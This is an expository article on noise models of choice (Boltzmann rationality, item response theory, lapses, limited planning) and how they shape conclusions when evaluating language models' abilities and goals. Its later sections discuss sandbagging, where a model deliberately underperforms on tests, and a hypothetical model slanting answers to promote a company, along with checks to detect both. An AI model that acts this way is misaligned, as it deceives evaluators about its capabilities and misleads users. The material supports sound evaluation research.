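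METR needed harder tasks because a logistic curve is hard to locate without failures. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the previous set, and that its estimated horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had already labelled any estimate above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The method is steadier within the range the tasks cover. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

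A horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but with different horizons, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### The case for one number

For ranking language models on a single benchmark, the choice between β, ability and accuracy matters less than all this might suggest. In the Rasch model, the best-fitting ability is the one that satisfies

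Σ xᵢ = Σ Pᵢ(θ)

where xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is just the number of right answers, and the right side rises with θ. So if every language model answers the same questions, ranking them by Rasch ability gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. If every wrong option on every question is worse than the correct one by the same amount, β gives that order too.

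The two-parameter model multiplies each xᵢ and Pᵢ by the question's discrimination, so right answers to more discriminating questions count for more. The ranking can then differ from a ranking by accuracy, but only because of these weights, which are hard to estimate from a few hundred language models and change when the question is translated.

One ability also seems to be enough for some varied benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam sorts its questions into eight subjects, and Sharma and colleagues found that these explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. In data simulated with a single ability, the subjects explained 3.1% on average, and only values above 4.2% would have been statistically significant. Two halves of the questions also ranked the language models almost identically, with a reliability of 0.96. The simulations show that the analysis would probably have detected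 clearly separate abilities but could have missed small differences between subjects. A model with one ability still differs from a model with one β, because it also gives each question a difficulty. The fitted difficulties in this study ranged from −2.06 to 5.67, and the single-β model has no parameter for them.

The evidence across benchmarks is mixed. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, language models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless requests. A single measure of strictness can still describe all three if the third score is reversed. But strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models on the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%.

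Capability benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly beating the larger o3. On one of their own tasks, writing a formal proof that a computer can check, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting a single ability for each benchmark worked better than fitting one ability across all six of their benchmarks or several abilities per benchmark.

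## Adding lapses, habits and task-specific noise to the choice rule

Item response theory repairs the single-β model by adding parameters for the questions. Another approach adds parameters for the chooser, each describing a particular kind of mistake. Psychologists and economists developed most of these parameters to model people and animals, and researchers have begun to fit them to language models.

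### Lapses

Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes become very rare once they are costly enough. Some choosers keep making them at a steady rate, however clear the right choice is. A lapse rate ε allows for this by assuming that the chooser ignores the options' values on a fraction ε of choices and picks one of the n options at random:

P(i) = (1 − ε) exp(βUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βUⱼ) + ε/n

Suppose a chooser picks at random between two options on 10% of choices and takes the better option on the rest. It errs on 5% of choices, because half of its random picks are correct. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2.94 also errs 5% of the time when the options differ in value by 1, but it errs more often when the difference is smaller and less often when it is larger.

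| Difference in utility | Errors with 10% lapses, otherwise perfect | Errors with β = 2.94, no lapses | Errors with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 19% | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.00004% | 5% |

Confusing the two can lead to bad predictions. Fitting β alone to the first chooser's decisions at a difference of 5 gives an estimate of 0.59, which predicts errors on 43% of choices at a difference of 0.5. The chooser still errs on only 5% of them.

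*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that when a model includes a lapse rate, poor decisions can be wrongly attributed to lapses, although leaving it out can underestimate how well people decide. The paper therefore uses a prior that limits the lapse rate. Adding a lapse rate also may not improve predictions. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, a learning model that already split β into seven components predicted choices slightly less well with a lapse rate than without one, though the difference was smaller than its standard error.

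Lapses can also come from exploration rather than inattention. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to choose between two actions and then changed the reward for one of them. Only the lapses associated with that action changed, which suggests that the rats were testing uncertain options.

With language models, apparent lapses can come from the researcher's software. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 returned an empty reply on 1,498 of 1,920 turns because its hidden reasoning had used up the token limit. The software recorded each empty reply as a decision to defect. The first version of the paper reported a β of 1.10 from these data, an estimate the researchers have since retracted. Adding a lapse rate would not have solved the problem, because it spreads lapses evenly over the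 options, and these were all recorded as defections.

### Habits and short planning

A chooser may also tend to repeat its last action. To capture this, researchers add a bonus b to that action:

P(i) ∝ exp(βUᵢ + bRᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 for the previous action and 0 for the others. A negative b describes a tendency to switch. With β = 2 and b = 1, the chooser repeats its last action half the time even if the alternative is better by 0.5. The position bonus described earlier has the same form, with Rᵢ marking the position instead.

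Other mistakes come from neglecting the future. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 shrinks the value of later rounds, so that an action is worth

Q(a) = immediate utility + δ × value of the best continuation

averaged over whatever chance events may follow. A chooser might instead plan ahead on some occasions and look only at the current round on others. If ω is the share of choices made with one-step planning, the choice probabilities are

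(1 − ω) × P(a, planning ahead) + ω × P(a, current round only)

This is a small mixture of rankings, one far-sighted and one short-sighted.

To see how these terms differ, suppose that giving up 2 units of utility now brings 3 in the next round. Refusing is then a mistake, because it loses a net gain of 1. In the last round, giving up the 2 units is a mistake because it brings nothing back. Each chooser below has one flaw and otherwise chooses perfectly.

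| Chooser | Refuses to pay when the later gain is 3 | Refuses when it is 10 | Pays in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts the future (δ = 0.5) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Often plans one step (ω = 0.3) | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Noisy (β = 0.85) | 30% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Lapses often (ε = 0.6) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last three look the same in the first column. They differ in the other columns because the researcher has changed the stakes and removed any future consequences of the choice.

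If the model of planning is wrong, the error affects the fitted β. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), people chose repeatedly among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes. A model in which people carried over only a rough impression of each airline from earlier routes predicted their choices best. The more sophisticated the model's use of past experience, the worse it fitted and the more decision noise it needed to resemble the participants.

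In games, planning also includes predicting the other player. In one common model, a level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and a level-2 player responds to level 1. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted a noisy version of this model to the choices of four open-weight language models in 144 two-player games. The fitted level was near 1 for Llama 3.1, two versions of Qwen2.5 and people, and 2.07 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS. The researchers stress that the higher level describes GPT-OSS's choices and does not show that its internal reasoning is deeper.

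They also found that the noise parameter is hard to estimate precisely when a model's choices are nearly deterministic. A β of 50 and a β of 100 might both predict that the model picks the best action more than 99% of the time. They therefore compared models by the average probability of the most likely action, which stays stable in such cases.

### A β that depends on the situation

People are more reliable in some situations than in others, and a single β can't represent this. In Lerner (2024), *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, β becomes a function of the state s, so the probability of a path through a series of states is

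P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

where r(s) is the reward in each state and the sum runs along the path. This is similar to giving each benchmark question its own discrimination.

Giving each state its own β(s) makes the scale problem worse. Choices left only the overall scale of the rewards unknown when all states shared one β, but now the scale is unknown in every state, so the relative sizes of rewards in different states are lost too.

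Lerner acknowledges this redundancy and proposes fitting several people who share one reward but have different β functions. That isn't enough if the functions can take any shape, because doubling the reward in one state and halving everyone's β there leaves the predicted choices the same. Lerner's model also requires the reward and each β function to be weighted sums of the same state features, which narrows the possibilities. The evidence that this works is preliminary and comes from simulated agents in a grid world.

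Another way out is to set β from outside information. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this for the human judgments that developers use to train language models. A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a judgment, and the judgment then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where k and θ are tuning constants. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a judgment with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so it has almost no effect on training. Models trained this way chose biased answers less often, even when three-quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. The labels simulated human bias, however, and the method still needed some examples with known biases to calibrate the detector.

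β can appear to fall as games become more complex when only the differences in payoff have changed. In Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, the Llama and Qwen models chose the action that game theory prescribes less often in more complex games, with correlations of about −0.4. Once they accounted for how strongly the payoffs favoured that action, only Llama still showed a clear decline. For the other models, a single β and smaller differences in payoff may be enough to explain the pattern.

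### The Preference-Behavior Model

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (October 2026) combine most of these repairs. Their Preference-Behavior Model gives action a the probability

P(a) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a)] + ε/n

Both p_full and p_one are Boltzmann rules with the repetition bonus b. p_full uses action values that look ahead to the end of the game, discounted by δ, while p_one uses only the current round. The look-ahead assumes that the agent will choose perfectly in later rounds. *Human irrationality* (2021) instead builds the Boltzmann rule into the planning itself, and represents optimism by changing the probabilities of future events.

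The utility of an outcome is

U = [m((1 − h)X + hY) − g|X − Y| + vE] / 10

where X is the agent's earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E an environmental outcome. The weight on money is m, of which a share h goes to the partner's earnings. A positive g means that the agent dislikes inequality, and a negative g that it likes it. The weights must satisfy m + |g| + v = 1, which fixes the scale that choices alone leave open. Even so, an agent with m = 0.5 needs twice the β of one with m = 1 to respond equally sharply to its own earnings, so β is hard to compare between agents with different preferences.

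The priors favour agents that plan ahead and rarely make mistakes. The priors for ε and ω are Beta(1, 4), which peaks at 0, and the prior for δ is Beta(4, 1), which peaks at 1. The prior for b is normal and centred on 0. The reciprocal of β has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.05, which puts the median β at about 30. At that value, a purely selfish agent choosing between two options that differ by one token takes the better one 95% of the time. The priors for the preference weights are uniform. When preferences and mistakes explain a choice equally well, the fit will therefore tend to attribute the choice to preferences.

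Abels and colleagues used three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In every round, the language model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, a contributed token costs the contributor more than it returns, but usually raises the players' combined earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions miss a threshold.
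- In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if it runs too low.

The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the language model didn't have to guess how the partner would behave.

Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played the games at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Each model played without a persona and as each of 24 personas, whose instructions ranged from pure self-interest to caring only about the environment or wanting more inequality. Every game had 500 scenarios. The models played 100 of them ten times each and the rest once, so each fit, which covered one model, persona and game, had about 1,400 episodes.

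The repeats help separate the mechanisms. If a model makes the same short-sighted choice in all ten repeats, discounting is a likely explanation. If it makes that choice in three repeats and the far-sighted choice in the other seven, occasional one-step planning fits better. A low β would spread choices over actions nearly as good as the best one, and lapses would spread them over all eleven actions.

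Repeating a task can't separate every pair of explanations. A low contribution may reflect indifference to the partner or neglect of later rounds, and a model could show either one on every attempt. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate all the parameters together, so that uncertainty about the mistakes carries over into the estimates of the preferences. *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* handles a similar problem more simply. Noise in its subjects' perception would look the same as noise in their choices, so the paper estimates the perceptual noise and fixes the choice noise.

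### Prediction on held-out scenarios

Abels and colleagues compared the full model with four restricted versions on scenarios they had left out of the fit. They used six measures, including the share of choices predicted correctly and the probability given to the language models' actual choices.

| Preferences | Planning and noise | Result against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| As the persona instructs | Perfect planning, almost no noise | Generally worse on all measures |
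| As the persona instructs | Perfect planning, fitted β | Significantly worse on all six measures in every game |
| As the persona instructs | All behavioural parameters fitted | Significantly worse on all six measures in every game |
| Fitted | Perfect planning, almost no noise | Worse on most measures |

Fitting the preferences clearly improved prediction, because the third version has the same behavioural terms as the full model and still predicted less well. The last row shows that allowing for mistakes also helped.

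The comparisons don't show how much each mechanism contributed, because none of them removes the lapse rate, the repetition bonus or the planning terms alone. They also leave out the most obvious alternative, the ordinary Boltzmann model with fitted preferences, perfect planning and a fitted β. All of the gain in the last row might therefore come from fitting β.

The size of the gain in probability is also a poor guide in the two versions with almost no noise. These set β to 10,000, so a single token shifts a selfish agent's log-odds by 1,000. An unexpected choice is then practically impossible under the model, and adding almost any noise improves the score enormously. Accuracy is a fairer test because it depends only on the most likely action.

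### From one task to another

Fitting the parameters separately for each game makes it easier to predict choices in that game, but the fitted parameters may not predict choices in other games. Abels and colleagues tested this by using all the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a nearly noiseless planner that followed the persona's instructions exactly.

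The transferred model usually matched or beat this planner's accuracy, and did so in every transfer to the collective-risk game. It was slightly less accurate than the planner for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two games, for all three language models and on all six measures. It may share features with both, since contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

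Preferences estimated from one-shot tasks carried over less well to the games. Abels and colleagues gave the same language models 15 sets of standard choices, such as dividing tokens with another person or giving up money for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models gave the other person's earnings about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings and less weight to the environment.

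Limited planning can't explain this mismatch. There is nothing left to plan in the last round, yet in every game the language models earned more for themselves in that round than the fit to the one-shot tasks predicted. That fit had its own β and lapse rate, so it already included some noise. Either the models' preferences depend on the setting, or the utility function omits something that differs between the settings.

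Persona instructions made the two kinds of estimate more alike, but differences remained. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.95 in the one-shot tasks, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Restraint there can both protect the stock and raise the player's own earnings, so the choices may not reveal which motive produced them.

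Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a starker change in noise between games. In their bluffing game, the fitted β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it was zero for every language model with usable data, with upper bounds below 0.002. Different payoff units can't explain this, because rescaling never turns a positive β into zero.

The models weren't choosing at random either, since they cooperated in about 90% of rounds. The more likely explanation is the utility function, which gives most weight to the immediate payoff. Defecting always has the higher payoff in the current round, so steady cooperation looks like a preference for the worse option, and the non-negative β that fits this best is zero. The bluffing estimates have a similar weakness, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated them with different payoffs from those in the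 game the models played.

Even rewording a game can change a model's behaviour a lot. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the bluffing game's story with a formal or minimal description, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate with low numbers rose from 8% to about 66%, while Haiku's stayed near 59%. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and persona, so their transfer results don't cover rewording.

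Studies of people suggest that β carries over between tasks better than other parameters do, but only partly. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five decision tasks. The parameters were mostly easy to recover from simulated data and stable over two weeks, but similar parameters from different tasks were generally unrelated, except for some that work like β. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* reports a similar pattern in 291 people across three learning tasks. Decision noise in one task helped to predict decision noise in another, though less well than the method would have allowed, while learning rates did not carry over at all.

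A parameter can therefore be stable for someone within one task and still predict little about their behaviour in the next. Abels and colleagues transferred preferences and behavioural parameters together, so their results don't show whether β itself transfers. They could test this by transferring only the preferences, refitting β on part of the data from the new game, and comparing predictions on the rest with those made using the transferred β.

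## What a wrong noise model does to conclusions about goals and ability

A noise model determines how strongly each answer counts as evidence about a language model's goals and abilities. A researcher who uses the wrong noise model can become almost certain of a false conclusion.

### Counting one error twenty times

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model which of two drugs is safer, and it names the more dangerous one, made by the company Acme. The model may have tried to answer accurately and made a mistake, or it may be trying to promote Acme. The evaluator assumes that a model aiming for accuracy errs on 20% of such questions (the Boltzmann rule with a utility gap of 1 and β = 1.39), and that a model promoting Acme would name Acme's drug 80% of the time. The evaluator's prior probability that the model is promoting Acme is 0.1%.

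One answer multiplies the odds of promotion by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the probability to 0.4%. The evaluator then repeats the question at temperature zero until there are 20 answers, all the same. Their meaning depends on the noise model:

| Assumption about errors | Probability of the 20 answers if the model aims for accuracy | Probability if it promotes Acme | Probability of promotion afterwards |
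|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw for each answer | 0.2²⁰, about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.8²⁰, about 0.012 | 99.9999999% |
| One fixed answer per question | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 90% likely to be fresh, 10% likely to be fixed | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.45% |

With greedy decoding, the answer is fixed apart from small numerical differences, so the other 19 answers add almost no evidence. The Boltzmann likelihood treats all 20 as independent, so it counts one error 20 times. An evaluator who assigns even a 10% prior probability to the error being fixed avoids the false certainty this creates, because a fixed error explains the repeated answers much better than independent errors do.

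Sampling at a higher temperature helps only partly, since answers to the same question still share its difficulty and wording. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when researchers treat such repeats as independent. *GYROval* cites a formula from survey research, the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing n by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Twenty answers are equivalent to 6.9 independent answers if ρ = 0.1, 1.9 if ρ = 0.5, and one if ρ = 1.

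The usual remedy is to treat all the answers to one question as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for clusters, and the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also puts paraphrases of a prompt in the same cluster. For one of its measurements, counting every response separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

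### Mistakes that look like preferences

New questions don't solve the problem if the same flaw causes an error on each of them. Suppose an agent can take a nearby prize worth 1 or a distant prize, and an observer wants to know whether the distant prize is worth 2 or 0.5. The agent takes the nearby prize in five different mazes. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, the agent has a 12% chance of doing so in each maze if the distant prize is worth 2, and a 73% chance if it is worth 0.5. An observer who starts from even odds therefore concludes, by about 8,700 to 1, that the distant prize is worth 0.5. But an agent that looks only a few steps ahead would take the nearby prize in either case, so the observer could learn nothing about the distant prize's value from its choices.

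*Human irrationality* describes a similar case in a simulated grid. In its experiments, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule did much more harm than switching from one kind of irrationality to another did when the observer modelled each correctly.

Language models can also make errors that look like preferences. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move step by step through mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

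*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a Boltzmann rule to agents' moves to estimate how much they value each state. A researcher who did the same with these mazes could conclude that the model values keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If the model did value keys, a researcher who assumed that only the goal square mattered would make the opposite mistake, counting the detours as noise and fitting a lower β.

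How much a wrong noise model distorts conclusions depends on how it is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference with the Boltzmann rule is robust to many wrong assumptions about behaviour, while inference that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an observer with the wrong value of β can still rank possible policies correctly. But this robustness does not extend to agents that choose a worse action more often than the best one, as a language model with a fixed error does.

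*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases chosen by an adversary can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under conditions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general limit. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. They assume that an observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), but already knows it completely, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

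Many combinations of reward and planner produce the same policy. For example, a model that answers most arithmetic questions correctly fits all of these descriptions:

| What the model wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Right answers | Well, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | It gives the same answers whatever it wants |
| Exactly the answers it gives | Perfectly |
| Any answers except the ones it gives | As badly as possible |
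| Wrong answers | It aims for what it wants least, with some mistakes |

The description in which the model wants wrong answers reverses both the reward and the planner. The Boltzmann rule allows the same reversal, because its probabilities depend only on the product of β and utility, which doesn't change when both switch sign. A researcher who requires β to be positive assumes that the agent tends to choose what it wants.

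This ambiguity could be a serious problem for anyone trying to help the agent. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour and under which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that ignores its reward, or a reward for doing exactly what the policy does, takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so these odd explanations are among the simplest. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer "wants right answers and picks the best option" over "wants wrong answers and picks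 the worst".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. This may be wrong if a model produces its answers by pursuing a goal. The shortest program for its policy may then contain that goal and planner, which would make the sensible explanation about as simple as any other. Simplicity would still not rule out the version that reverses the signs of both the goal and the planner.

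*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about records of past behaviour. If two possible worlds produce records with the same statistical distribution but the correct action differs between them, any method that relies only on the record must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the record is.

### Assumptions that make the inference possible

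An observer can still infer goals by adding assumptions about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as rational and can't be inferred from observation. If researchers know which flaws to expect, they can build those flaws into the planner, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does for false beliefs and for plans that the agent later abandons.

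Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried weaker assumptions. They simulated agents in grid worlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and inconsistent ones, with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned how each agent planned and inferred its rewards. They measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

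| Assumption | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| It plans the same way on every task, and some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| It plans the same way on every task, and nearly optimally | 86.4% |
| It plans the same way on every task | 2.6% |

It was therefore enough to assume that the agent was nearly optimal, or to know some of its rewards, to get useful results. The neural network also introduced errors. For an optimal agent, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum.

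Good predictions did not show that the inferred goal was right. The method that scored 2.6% predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves when the walls were rearranged, compared with 63.6% for the version that also assumed near-optimality. Errors in a method's model of how the agent plans can compensate for errors in the reward it infers. Steinhardt and Evans point out more generally that accuracy on observed data is weak evidence that a method has inferred hidden quantities correctly.

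When the Boltzmann assumption is right, it lets an observer infer more about an agent's goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible as it learns. In general, an observer can learn only which action such an agent prefers in each situation. If the agent also follows the Boltzmann rule, the observer can estimate the whole reward function with a known limit on the error.

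Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the maze from GPT-OSS's internal activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from false beliefs about the maze rather than the lack of a goal.

However, some of those matches could be coincidence, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open maze. GPT-OSS's moves also matched the best moves in the real maze more often (87%) than the best moves on the reconstructed map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced the probe's blurred estimates to one location each for the agent and the goal.

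### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the Boltzmann rule to measure how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over the system's own behaviour. Here d is the action the system took, n is the number of options, and π_β(d) is the probability of that action under the Boltzmann rule. MEG therefore measures how much better the best-fitting Boltzmann chooser predicts the system than random guessing does. Doubling every utility does not change MEG, because the best-fitting β halves.

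In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, or 0.19. The formula gives these scores for other mice:

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
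| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left may not want cheese, or it may want cheese but be unable to smell it on the right. Its MEG score is zero in both cases, because a single β can't describe a mouse that always reaches cheese on the left and never reaches cheese on the right. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not proof that there is none. The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because MEG ignores whether a mouse goes toward the cheese or away from it, though MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version.

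In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that the measure does not distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They conclude that such scores reflect how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

MEG also isn't informative about the text a language model writes, because any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models with a different measure:

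(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Researchers asked eight models to build towers from simulated blocks, and estimated each model's abilities from separate tests of skills such as measuring a block. They scored each model by how much of the possible improvement over random choices it achieved. If random choices gave a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities 18 cm and its actual attempt 17.4 cm, the score would be 0.8. Most of these models, all available by early 2025, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat.

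This measure compares results, so it doesn't require errors to have a particular shape. But it does assume the model does its best on the separate tests. A model that also held back on those tests would appear less capable and could then score close to 1.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines sandbagging as a model strategically understating its abilities. An evaluator who attributes a sandbagging model's low β to a lack of knowledge will underestimate what the model can do.

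Accuracy below chance is one warning sign that a model is deliberately underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from psychological tests for people who fake poor performance. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a guesser, so a much lower score suggests that they know which answers to avoid. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets ten or fewer right only about once in 7,300 tests. A fit that doesn't allow negative values of β would miss this sign.

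Honest models can also score below chance, because of shared misconceptions or wrong answer keys. A score below chance is therefore more suspicious on questions where weaker models score close to chance.

A score at or above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small models instructed to underperform, and none of the 12 combinations it examined scored significantly below chance. The models instead shifted towards particular answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studied this shift by shuffling the options, but warns that a sophisticated model might show neither below-chance scores nor a position shift.

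Comparisons can reveal other signs. A model may fail easy questions while passing hard ones, the pattern that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to detect selective caution. *Below-Chance Blindness*, citing Tice and colleagues, notes that a model may also improve when researchers add noise to it, although noise would normally make it worse.

### Checks that separate the explanations

An evaluator can change the test in ways that should affect noise, fixed errors and unexpected goals differently:

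| Check | Boltzmann noise | Fixed bias or false belief | A different goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the answer | The right answer is the most common | The same wrong answer usually returns | The same wrong answer usually returns |
| Reorder the options | Errors stay about as common | Errors follow the position, if position caused them | Errors follow the favoured option |
| Reword the question | Errors stay about as common | Errors change if the wording caused them | Errors stay if the meaning is the same |
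| Raise the cost of an error | Errors become rarer | Errors may not change | Errors stop once they cost more than the goal is worth |
| Try new tasks | Errors are most common when options are close in value | Errors appear wherever the same flaw matters | Errors appear wherever they serve the goal |

Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their mazes, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected GPT-OSS's performance, so a preference for particular directions probably doesn't explain its errors.

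To find out why the model picks up useless keys, researchers could make the detour longer. If the model values keys, it should stop collecting them once the length of the detour outweighs a key's value to it. If it believes that it needs the key to reach the goal, it should keep collecting them as long as the goal is worth the trip. This test works only if extra steps make the model less likely to choose a route.

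New tasks are most useful when the explanations predict different answers. In the drug example, the evaluator could replace the 20 repeats with 20 different pairs in which Acme's drug is more dangerous. If the model named Acme's drug in 16 of them, the odds of promotion would rise by a factor of 4¹², about 17 million, and they would fall by the same factor if it did so in only four.

Those calculations still assume that errors on different pairs are independent. A model that wrongly believed Acme's drugs were generally safer could also name them in 16 pairs without trying to promote the company. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator could show the model clear trial results in which Acme's drug did worse. A mistaken model should usually change its answer, while one promoting Acme would have a reason not to.
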